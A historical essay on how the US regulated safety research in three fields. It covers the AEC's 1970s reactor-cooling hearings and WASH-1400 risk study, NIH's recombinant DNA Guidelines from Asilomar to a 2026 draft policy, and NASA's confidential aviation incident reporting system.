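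Cherry asked the members of Hanauer's task force whether any of them could not support the official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one quantity in the computer programs were 20% lower, which was within the measurement uncertainty, cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Hanauer disagreed, but admitted under questioning that Lauben understood that part of the problem better than he did.

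P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had cancelled, testified that many colleagues shared his concerns. When asked to prove it, he read out 28 names. J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research for the Idaho contractor, said that Shaw's office reviewed reports before publication and had made his staff remove nearly all discussion of what the Idaho tests meant for real reactors. He called this "an inhibition of free and open discussion" and said that Shaw's deputy wanted to avoid public inquiries. Shaw accepted the word "censoring" but said the practice kept speculation out of reports.

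Rosen had lost his post and moved to an advisory one as the hearings began. Haire also lost his job after testifying, and the AEC denied that this was a reprisal. An AEC lawyer accidentally gave Ford a list of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

James Schlesinger, the AEC's new chairman, asked Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, to tell his staff to testify without reservation. Weinberg passed the message on, but he complained that the AEC should have consulted its laboratories when it wrote the criteria and not only when it had to defend them.

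Ford and Kendall did not claim to know more than the engineers. Kendall told the hearing that the trouble with Oak Ridge's experts was "that they are not heard", whereas he could speak freely because the AEC did not employ him. The laboratories had produced the evidence, but it took a public hearing and an opposing lawyer to get it to the people writing the rules.

In December 1973 the AEC lowered the cladding temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F. Its regulatory staff had recommended the change because of data from embrittlement experiments, according to the staff's closing statement. This is unusually direct evidence that laboratory work changed a binding rule. The new rule also limited oxidation, which makes cladding brittle, to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. Both limits are still in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

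The change's effect on reactor safety is less clear. Kendall called the revisions largely "cosmetic", since nobody had yet tested a full emergency cooling system. The AEC had told its licensing boards in autumn 1972 to go ahead with 17 plants while the hearings were still running. Three of the four manufacturers thought even the interim criteria were too strict. In *Physics Today*, Leeper (1973) argued that computer simulations, checked against various experiments, gave assurance that emergency systems would cope. Walker writes that the critics neglected favourable test results and that the technical problems eventually proved solvable. LOFT finally tested a pipe break on a working nuclear core in December 1978, and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The critics were therefore probably too pessimistic about the equipment, although neither side had the evidence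 to know that in 1972.

### Splitting the Commission

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist who became chairman of the AEC in early 1973, took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw that May. The trade press reported that researchers in Idaho were "dancing in the streets". Primack and von Hippel thought the change did not address the main problem, which was that the same five commissioners still both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

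The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 abolished the AEC. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the laboratories and reactor development to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office so that it would not depend on reactor promoters for evidence. The office still pays the national laboratories for much of its work, so the regulator shares its experts with a department that develops reactors.

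The hearings were only one cause of the split. Environmental groups had beaten the AEC in court in 1971, and the White House wanted to combine energy research in one agency. The AEC had not simply obeyed the industry, either. Walker points out that its regulators kept reactors out of city centres and demanded stronger pressure vessels over manufacturers' objections. The conflict of interest was clearest in the AEC's decisions about what to investigate and publish, and a research body's authority rests on those decisions.

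In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, finds real gains in efficiency from the current reforms but warns that badly targeted changes could undermine public confidence.

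### Putting numbers on an accident

The AEC's most lasting contribution to safety was a study it commissioned, the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400. The agency's leaders wanted to replace WASH-740, an earlier study that gave a frightening number of deaths from a reactor accident without a credible probability of one. In 1972 they recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate that probability. According to Wellock, the AEC's general manager expected the new study to "bury" the old one. Saul Levine of the AEC's staff managed the project day to day. Nearly 60 experts worked on it over three years, and the study appeared in draft in August 1974 and in final form in October 1975.

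Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents will happen and how much harm they will do. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. Each path through the tree ends in a different outcome. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works back to the component failures that could cause it. Bell Labs devised fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme, and Rasmussen's team combined them with event trees to cover a whole power station.

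Suppose that an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one valve that both need. In this illustration, each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the valve sticks once in 1,000. The probability of losing both pumps is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The system fails if both pumps fail or the valve sticks, so the fault tree adds the two probabilities to get 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011.

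The event tree uses that result. If a small pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the frequency of a core melting as a result is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about 1.1 in a million per year. If containment then fails one time in ten, the frequency of a large release of radioactivity is about 1.1 in 10 million per year. A large pipe that breaks a tenth as often adds only a tenth as much risk, though regulators had concentrated on large pipes.

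Multiplying the pumps' failure rates is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance worker making the same mistake on each. The probability of losing both pumps then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the probability of losing the whole system nearly doubles, to 0.0021.

Rasmussen had expected to confirm that a core would melt about once in a million years of operation. His team instead estimated once in 17,000 years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and failures with a common cause. Little came from the sudden break of a large pipe, which participants in the hearings had argued over for 18 months. The study also estimated that most meltdowns would harm few people. Its executive summary emphasised this more reassuring result and compared the risk from reactors favourably with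 the risks from aeroplane crashes and natural disasters, whose frequency was far better known.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Kendall and a colleague had already attacked the draft, claiming that the risk in the early 1980s would be over 400 times greater than predicted, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. In 1977 the NRC appointed an outside group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group was hard to dismiss as partisan because its seven members, listed in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), included both Frank von Hippel, who had co-written the sympathetic account of the hearings, and Herbert Kouts, whom Ray had put in charge of safety research after removing it from Shaw.

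The group praised the method but, by the NRC's account, called some of the calculations "indefensible". It could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it judged that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the report so hard to follow that other experts could not easily check it, and found the summary a poor guide to the contents. But the electricity industry's research institute argued in its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* that the figures were most likely too pessimistic.

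In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's executive summary and said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall risk reliable, but it did not reject the method. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, a television discussion broadcast the following week, described the decision as a psychological boost for opponents of nuclear power.

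About two months later, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal water supply to its steam generators, and closed valves blocked the backup supply. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water drained away as it would through a small broken pipe. The emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back. Part of the core melted, though containment held and little radioactivity escaped.

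The Three Mile Island accident combined a small leak with human error and involved no break in a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and human error as major sources of risk. The study's reputation recovered quickly, and Wellock calls it prophetic, though that applies more to its account of how accidents happen than to its numbers. The team had analysed two plants, neither of the Three Mile Island design. American power reactors had run for about 400 years in total by then, so at the study's estimate of one in 17,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a melted core somewhere was between 2 and 3%. One accident cannot show that the estimate was wrong, but it does not support the lower figures that the AEC had expected.

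The NRC began using probabilistic risk assessment widely in the 1980s, while the utilities set up a safety institute of their own. The NRC says the method now plays a major role in regulation, combined with engineering judgement. It helps the staff decide what to inspect and whether to allow changes to a plant. Under guidance from 1998, for example, they treat a change as very small if it raises the estimated frequency of core damage by less than one in a million per year. Under the limits that came out of the 1973 hearings, by contrast, a plant's owner must show that emergency cooling would keep the cladding below 2,200°F after a large pipe break, however unlikely the break is.

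## The US National Institutes of Health and the rules for recombinant DNA

In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. NIH cannot license laboratories or shut them down, but within months other federal agencies were also applying its rules. Like the AEC, NIH oversaw research that it also funded. But it wrote its rules largely in public and before anyone knew of an accident.

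### Why the scientists asked for a pause

A gene is a stretch of DNA that carries the instructions for a protein. To move a gene between species, researchers cut DNA from two organisms with enzymes that leave matching ends, then mix the pieces so that some join. One piece, the vector, carries the foreign DNA into a host cell. It may come from a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome. The host copies the foreign gene every time it divides, and the resulting group of identical cells is called a clone. By 1976 researchers had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976).

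Recombinant DNA experiments worried people because *E. coli*, the bacterium used in them, also lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A student in his laboratory wondered whether the virus would multiply in bacteria. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg that June to object. Berg consulted other scientists and put off inserting the virus into bacteria.

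Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH from 1975 to 1981, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that many molecular biologists had only rudimentary training in handling germs. They worked with viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily defer certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. The group included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had worked out how to clone genes in plasmids. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

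### From Asilomar to the Guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists from 15 countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. After three and a half days, the participants agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated hazard of each experiment, and not to do the most dangerous experiments.

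NIH turned this agreement into rules. It had set up its committee, later known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, in October 1974, and the members first met immediately after Asilomar. On their advice, NIH adopted the Asilomar recommendations as a stopgap. The committee's July 1975 draft drew many critical letters, mostly from people who thought it was too lax. In December, the members compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976 and released the Guidelines on 23 June.

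Under federal law, agencies are supposed to study the environmental effects of a step like issuing the Guidelines before they take it, but Fredrickson issued them first and did the study afterwards. He did not wait because laboratories were more likely to let something escape while they had no rules, and because NIH believed that prompt release would encourage scientists beyond its control to accept the Guidelines. NIH stated openly that one of its objectives was to influence other agencies, private laboratories and foreign countries.

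### How an experiment got its containment level

Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, explained the scheme to other scientists in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Every permitted experiment needed a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4. Experiments in *E. coli* also needed a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3, so that each kind of containment would back up the other.

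P1 required standard good practice in microbiology. P2 and P3 added training, equipment and restrictions, including safety cabinets and, at P3, lower air pressure than in the rest of the building, so that air flowed only inward. P4 required a sealed facility. NIH had one in a trailer behind a barbed-wire fence on its Maryland campus, with airlocks, showers and cabinets that workers could reach into only through attached gloves, according to Time's 1977 cover story *Doomsday*.

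For biological containment, researchers used organisms that would do badly outside the laboratory. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with vectors that do not spread easily. K-12 came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. It does not normally settle in the human gut, but it survives passing through, so it might transfer foreign DNA to the bacteria that live there. EK2 required a strain or vector deliberately weakened so that, in laboratory tests, the inserted DNA survived in no more than one cell in 100 million outside special conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system whose weakness researchers had confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates.

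Roy Curtiss, a member of the advisory committee, built the first certified EK2 bacterium, called χ1776. It needed nutrients that the gut does not supply, and bile killed it. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system.

The required levels depended mainly on where the foreign DNA came from. The table lists some of these levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an organism's DNA and clones the fragments without knowing what each contains.

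| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P3, or P4 | EK3 with P3, EK2 with P4 |
| Other mammals, and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no potent toxin | P2 | EK2 |
| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 | EK1 |

In the mid-1970s several laboratories wanted to clone the chicken gene for ovalbumin, the main protein in egg white. A shotgun experiment with chicken DNA required P3 and EK2. If a researcher instead started with a gene purified to at least 99% of the DNA by weight, and showed that it contained nothing harmful, one of the two levels could drop a step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the researcher had isolated a single clone, studied it rigorously and found no harmful genes, the work could continue at P2 and EK1.

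The Guidelines prohibited, at least for the time being, cloning DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, cloning genes for potent toxins, and releasing any recombinant organism into the environment. Researchers needed an exception from the committee to grow more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

The scheme was precise, but it was based mostly on informed guesswork. Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in people and primate tissue might carry viruses that infect people, though nobody had measured either risk. NIH acknowledged that confidence in the rules rested "essentially upon the judgment of scientists", and it set the containment levels high, intending to lower them as evidence came in.

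### The grant as a lever, and who was out of its reach

The Guidelines took effect on release and bound NIH's own laboratories and everyone who held its grants or contracts. Applicants had to estimate the hazards of their experiments and name the containment they would use. Each institution had to set up a biohazard committee to inspect and certify its facilities. The scientists who reviewed the grant application for NIH then checked the applicant's hazard estimate. The biohazard committees became today's institutional biosafety committees. They need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* notes, and most now also review other dangerous biological work.

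By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense, NASA and the federal energy research agency were applying the NIH rules to their own grantees. An interagency committee later brought in the other federal funders, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Most recombinant DNA research in the 1970s was federally funded, so the rules covered nearly all of it even though they were only a condition of grants.

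The main exception to the rules was industry. Congress debated bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them. Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to the committee, whose members had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets. Approval helped the companies by reassuring the public and the regulators they would later need. In Britain, safety regulations required anyone doing genetic manipulation, including companies, to notify the authorities from 1978.

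NIH used its control over funding to penalise Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1980 Cline used recombinant DNA without authorisation to try to treat two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. Fredrickson appointed a group of NIH employees to investigate, and they found that Cline had broken the Guidelines and the federal rules protecting human subjects. The penalties affected his existing NIH grants and his chances of new ones for three years.

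Two teams in the close race to clone the insulin gene gave up time because of the rules, which is better evidence that ordinary practice changed. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco cloned a rat insulin gene in a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the clones and started again. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard wanted to clone the human insulin gene, which required P4 containment, so they flew to Porton Down, a British military research site with a suitable laboratory, as Stephen Hall recounts in *Invisible Frontiers* (1987). The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their samples. Their competitors at Genentech succeeded first by building the gene chemically, which did not require P4.

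### A city council writes its own rules

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in its biology building in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of Harvard's own scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. In July the city council asked the universities to halt P3 work while a board of residents studied the question. The board's members had no expertise in the field. They included a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

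Some critics questioned whether anyone would follow the rules. In a debate that The Harvard Crimson printed as *Should Recombinant DNA Work End* (1976), a Harvard biologist pointed out that every containment level required insect control, but the building was full of red ants that nobody could get rid of.

In January 1977 the residents recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance to that effect in February, which made the Guidelines law in Cambridge for everybody, whoever paid for the work. Biotechnology companies later moved there in large numbers, so a binding local rule evidently did not drive them away.

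### Feeding a mouse virus to mice

NIH had promised to revise the Guidelines in light of evidence, and some of the early arguments for relaxing them were theoretical. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, argued in The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin, Pasteur, and the Andromeda Strain* that critics had overlooked natural selection. He reasoned that a bacterium burdened with foreign genes would lose out to its wild relatives. NIH had similarly calculated that if an altered strain made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than the natural one, it would fall to one cell in a million after roughly 200 generations, or between eight and nine days at one generation an hour. NIH added that the argument fails if the new gene helps the bacterium, for example by making it resistant to an antibiotic.

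Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, directly tested the worst case, in which bacteria release a working virus inside an animal. They used polyoma, which gave them a good chance of detecting such a release because it infects mice very easily and leaves antibodies in the blood even after a mild infection. It does not appear to infect people. They and their colleagues inserted the virus's complete DNA into a plasmid and put the plasmid into χ1776. They then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection, and later tested the animals' blood for antibodies.

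A resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to keep the experiment out of the P4 laboratory at nearby Fort Detrick, a former germ-warfare centre, but the judge let it proceed. The team published the results in *Science* in March 1979. None of the mice that received the live bacteria became infected. The purified plasmid did not infect mice either. The viral DNA did infect them once the researchers had cut it out of the plasmid, so the DNA was still functional.

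A second set of tests used lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, as the vector. Polyoma DNA is a ring that researchers must cut open to insert, so the vector's DNA interrupts a single inserted copy. Two copies inserted end to end contain one unbroken copy between them, which a mouse cell can splice out. Lambda carrying the two joined copies infected some mice when the researchers injected it, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

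NIH and most virologists took the results as reassuring, since even a deliberately dangerous combination was much safer than the natural virus. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon disagreed, arguing in *Nature* that December that the infections were cause for concern. Others noted that in separate tests by Stuart Levy, supposedly disabled strains had survived better than expected. Both objections have some force, because Rowe and Martin tested one virus in one kind of animal. But the fear in 1974 had been that bacteria would carry tumour viruses into people's intestines. Feeding the bacteria to mice was a fair test of that route, and it produced no infections.

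### How the rules loosened

By late 1977 some of the scientists who had asked for the pause thought they had exaggerated the danger. Specialists in infectious disease had concluded that adding a piece of foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a germ capable of causing an epidemic. Researchers were also finding signs that bacteria can recombine foreign DNA on their own.

Changing the rules still took time. NIH issued the first major revision only in December 1978, before Rowe and Martin had published. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served three terms on the committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy that the original levels were less of a problem than the lack of a clear procedure for revising them. Without one, he says, any proposal to relax the rules looked like a breach of them. By early 1979 Singer herself worried that the committee was becoming "ponderous".

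After that the committee moved quickly. In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment required for most K-12 experiments to P1, so a researcher who had needed P3 and a weakened strain for the chicken shotgun experiment in 1976 could do it in an ordinary laboratory with an ordinary strain. In 1980 and 1981 some of the organisers of Asilomar wanted to abolish the committee and make the Guidelines voluntary. Fredrickson and the committee's chairman, Ray Thornton, a former congressman, relaxed the rules further but kept the committee and the mandatory Guidelines. By about 1982 NIH had handed most of the remaining oversight to the local committees.

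### Self-government, and who was left out

Walters considers the episode a model for introducing a new technology. He estimates that it delayed research by at most two or three years, and he thinks the caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975. He believes the public was more willing to trust scientists later because they had warned about the risks of their own work although no harm had been proven.

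The absence of accidents is weak support for this view. If recombinant DNA in K-12 was never very dangerous, as later evidence suggests, containment had little to prevent. The rules did let researchers continue while the danger was unknown, and gave them a procedure, though slow, for finding out that they could relax the precautions.

The most serious criticism is about how the scientists chose the question. Sheldon Krimsky in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) and Susan Wright in *Molecular Politics* (1994) describe how the organisers of Asilomar confined it to laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and genetically altering people. This turned a broad public question into a technical one that molecular biologists were best placed to answer. At the time, *Dealing With Experts*, in the radical scientists' magazine Science for the People, argued more bluntly that researchers whose careers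 depend on a discovery weigh its risks and benefits differently from most working people.

One practical reply is that a three-day meeting that tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering would probably have settled nothing, and laboratories would have resumed work without rules. Weapons also needed a different remedy. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states, came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union joined the treaty and then secretly engineered disease organisms for military use, which no condition on an American grant could have stopped. NIH did include a section on deliberate misuse in its environmental statement.

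The complaint that the public had too little say is harder to dismiss. Even Walters concedes that the invitation list for Asilomar was narrow and the meeting only partly open. Outsiders gained influence later, but mainly because politicians insisted. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, pressed NIH to widen the committee's membership in late 1978, and Cambridge residents became involved because their mayor took up the issue. The residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists, which suggests that NIH had less to fear from them than some researchers thought.

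Walters also thinks that the agency that funds research should not, in principle, also oversee it. NIH managed to do both because the committee met in public and published a large record, and because Fredrickson briefed its members regularly but left them free to reach their own conclusions. He spent about half his time on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1978, and an arrangement that relies on such a conscientious director might not survive his departure. The AEC, by contrast, had cut discussion out of its laboratories' reports.

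### Gene therapy and the end of the committee's case reviews

The committee eventually took up one of the questions left out at Asilomar. After a presidential commission reported on human genetic engineering in 1982, it agreed to review proposals for gene therapy, which treats disease by changing a patient's genes. A working group under Walters wrote guidance for applicants, and NIH researchers carried out the first authorised experiment in 1990.

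The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can legally forbid a trial, was meanwhile building its own expertise. In July 1996 NIH announced in *Recombinant DNA Research* that it intended to terminate the committee. The American Society for Microbiology and others objected, partly because the committee reviewed proposals in public while the FDA did so in private. The committee survived, but with less authority. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and demands for closer oversight grew again.

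NIH proposed in August 2018 to stop duplicating the FDA's work and return the Guidelines to their original focus on biosafety. The change took effect in April 2019. NIH stopped reviewing individual gene therapy trials, renamed the committee, and broadened its role to advising on emerging technologies. Local committees still had to approve the trials' safety arrangements.

### The 2026 draft

NIH announced in September 2025 that it would modernise its biosafety rules (NIH, 2025). It held six regional listening sessions and received more than 200 comments. On 19 August 2026 it published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines, and it accepted comments until 19 October. The policy was still a draft in late 2026.

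Whether the Guidelines apply to research depends on the technique used, whatever the organism. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would instead cover any laboratory research that involves disease organisms, toxins or genetically modified cells and has a known or potential risk to human health. This would correct an oddity that dates from 1976, because a natural germ can be more dangerous than a modified one. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants. A single member of a local committee could approve some low-risk work that currently needs the full committee's approval. Disputes over publishing and funding dangerous virus research are handled separately.

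Since June 2025, the local committees have had to post their meeting minutes online. The draft would also require them to post all their incident reports, including those on minor accidents that NIH itself does not need to see, according to the table of changes from NIH (2026). Institutions could, however, report near misses confidentially to a new federally funded research and development centre, which would remove identifying details and look for patterns. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment.

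Before the draft appeared, ABSA International (2026), the association for biosafety professionals, supported stronger local committees but asked NIH to check whether new rules would duplicate or contradict existing ones.

The new policy would still depend on grants for enforcement. It would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects funded by others, and NIH could cut off funding over violations. Companies without NIH money would only be encouraged to comply. Such companies matter more than they did in 1976. In 1986 American industry spent slightly less on health research than the federal government, $6.2 billion against $6.8 billion. By 1995 it was spending more, $18.6 billion against $13.4 billion.

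The same problem affects a new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop suppliers from selling dangerous sequences to the wrong customers. The policy covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (November 2026) proposes an act of Congress as the remedy.

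## Reporting aviation mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator

On 1 December 1974, strong crosswinds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 diverted to nearby Dulles. A controller cleared the crew for the approach while they were 44 miles out, on a route with no clearly defined minimum altitudes. The captain took this as permission to descend straight to 1,800 feet, an altitude the chart gave for a later part of the approach. He noticed the chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet for an earlier stretch, discussed it with his crew and decided the clearance let him go lower. The aircraft was in cloud when it hit a Virginia mountainside at about 1,670 feet, killing all 92 people on board.

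The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American air crashes. Its *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) attributes the Berryville crash to the crew's decision to descend, which it traces to unclear air traffic procedures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and also runs air traffic control, had known about the confusion for several years.

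Another airline's crew had made the same mistake about six weeks earlier. Connell (2017), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, identifies the airline as United. In January 1974 United had invited its pilots to report safety problems to the company anonymously and had promised not to punish them. In October a crew reported that they had descended to 1,800 feet while still about 25 nautical miles from the radio beacon at Dulles, and had realised their error only after landing.

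United contacted the control tower at Dulles and asked several of its pilots to read the chart, all of whom read it correctly. It then reminded its crews that the words "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude. It made no recommendation to the FAA, and it had no regular way to warn TWA. Because United had contacted the tower, the FAA's staff there knew something of the incident, but the agency had no formal system for collecting reports of unsafe flight procedures around airports. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept such things to themselves because they feared punishment.

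### Why pilots did not trust the FAA

In spring 1975 the FAA started its own Aviation Safety Reporting Program and offered to waive disciplinary action against most people who reported an incident promptly. Most aviation organisations opposed the program. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces much of their distrust to an FAA study of near-collisions that ran from 1968 to 1971. People who had contributed to the study believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA had also promised them immunity and then withdrawn it, and the number of reports then collapsed.

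The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA could not fine a pilot or suspend a licence, and researchers at its Ames Research Center in California were already studying human error in flying. They could learn little from accidents about why people make mistakes. Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that accidents are rare, the pilots often die in them, and survivors may fear a lawsuit. Reynard directed the new programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), for many years.

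NASA and the FAA signed an agreement on the reporting system in August 1975, and the system opened on 15 April 1976. Organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners agreed to recommend it after winning two changes, which kept airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. They also gained seats on a committee that advised NASA.

NASA received 1,464 reports in the first three months of its Aviation Safety Reporting System (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1*). About 99% of the reporters identified themselves well enough for staff to contact them. Eisenbraun puts the increase in reports over the FAA's programme at roughly tenfold. Both programmes offered to waive discipline, so having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably explains much of the difference, although the organisations' support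 must have helped.

### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misunderstands a clearance and flies 500 feet below the assigned altitude. To qualify for protection from penalties, she must send NASA a report within ten days, online or by post. She puts her name, address and telephone number on an identification strip at the top of the form.

Two analysts read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the sender's name still attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the NTSB and the FAA, also with the name attached.

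The first officer's report involves neither, so it stays with NASA. An analyst may telephone her for more detail. In 1979 the staff tried to call back about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. The system's mandate forbids the staff to ask the controller or anyone else whether her account is true. Once they have what they need, they stamp the strip with the date and return it to her as proof that she reported. NASA keeps no copy of the strip and removes other details that could identify her or anyone else involved.

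If the captain has reported the same event, the staff combine the two accounts. They analyse only some reports in full. Connell lists several kinds that they always code in detail, including near-collisions in the air, loss of control and flight towards terrain. NASA puts the coded accounts in a public database and destroys the originals. It also includes some accounts in *Callback*, a monthly newsletter it has published since 1979.

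If a report points to a continuing hazard, the staff send an alert message to whoever can deal with it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. NASA cannot order the recipient to act.

### What the immunity covers

A federal regulation forbids the FAA to use a report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. But the FAA may learn about the first officer's mistake from radar or from the controller. It can then investigate and formally find that she broke the rules. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will still not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets all of these conditions:

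- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of the aviation rules in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

The finding itself still matters, because she would not have this protection if she made another mistake in the next five years. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

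The original terms were more generous. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1976), a report filed within five days protected everyone involved in the incident, whether or not they had written it. In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, announced that he would end the waiver and keep only the promise of anonymity. He said the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. He added that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

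Bond also argued that the FAA already knew about most of the problems that NASA reported. The aviation organisations were furious. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, ask NASA within 45 days whether anyone had filed a report. Under Bond's compromise, from July 1979 the waiver protected only people who filed their own reports and had no earlier violation on their record, while the ban on using the reports themselves became a federal regulation.

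The narrower waiver did not stop people from reporting. Reynard later wrote that such a system might conceivably work without waiving penalties, but not without a guarantee that the regulator would never use the reports. The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

### Two million reports and some repainted tarmac

NASA received about 400 reports a month, or 4,800 a year, in the early days. Two decades later it received 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). The later figures in the table come from Connell and NASA.

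| Year | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 1976 (first three months) | 1,464 |
| 2007 | 45,603 |
| 2016 | 91,970 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |

By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million safety reports and sent more than 8,150 alerts, according to its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

One of the first alerts concerned an incident that closely resembled the TWA crash. On a moonless night in 1976, a controller cleared a private pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, then gave him a new heading. The pilot saw warning lights on obstructions ahead and asked three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. Another pilot had already reported the same problem. After NASA's alert, the FAA told the Las Vegas tower to stop assigning altitudes below the safe minimum to aircraft flying by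 visual rules.

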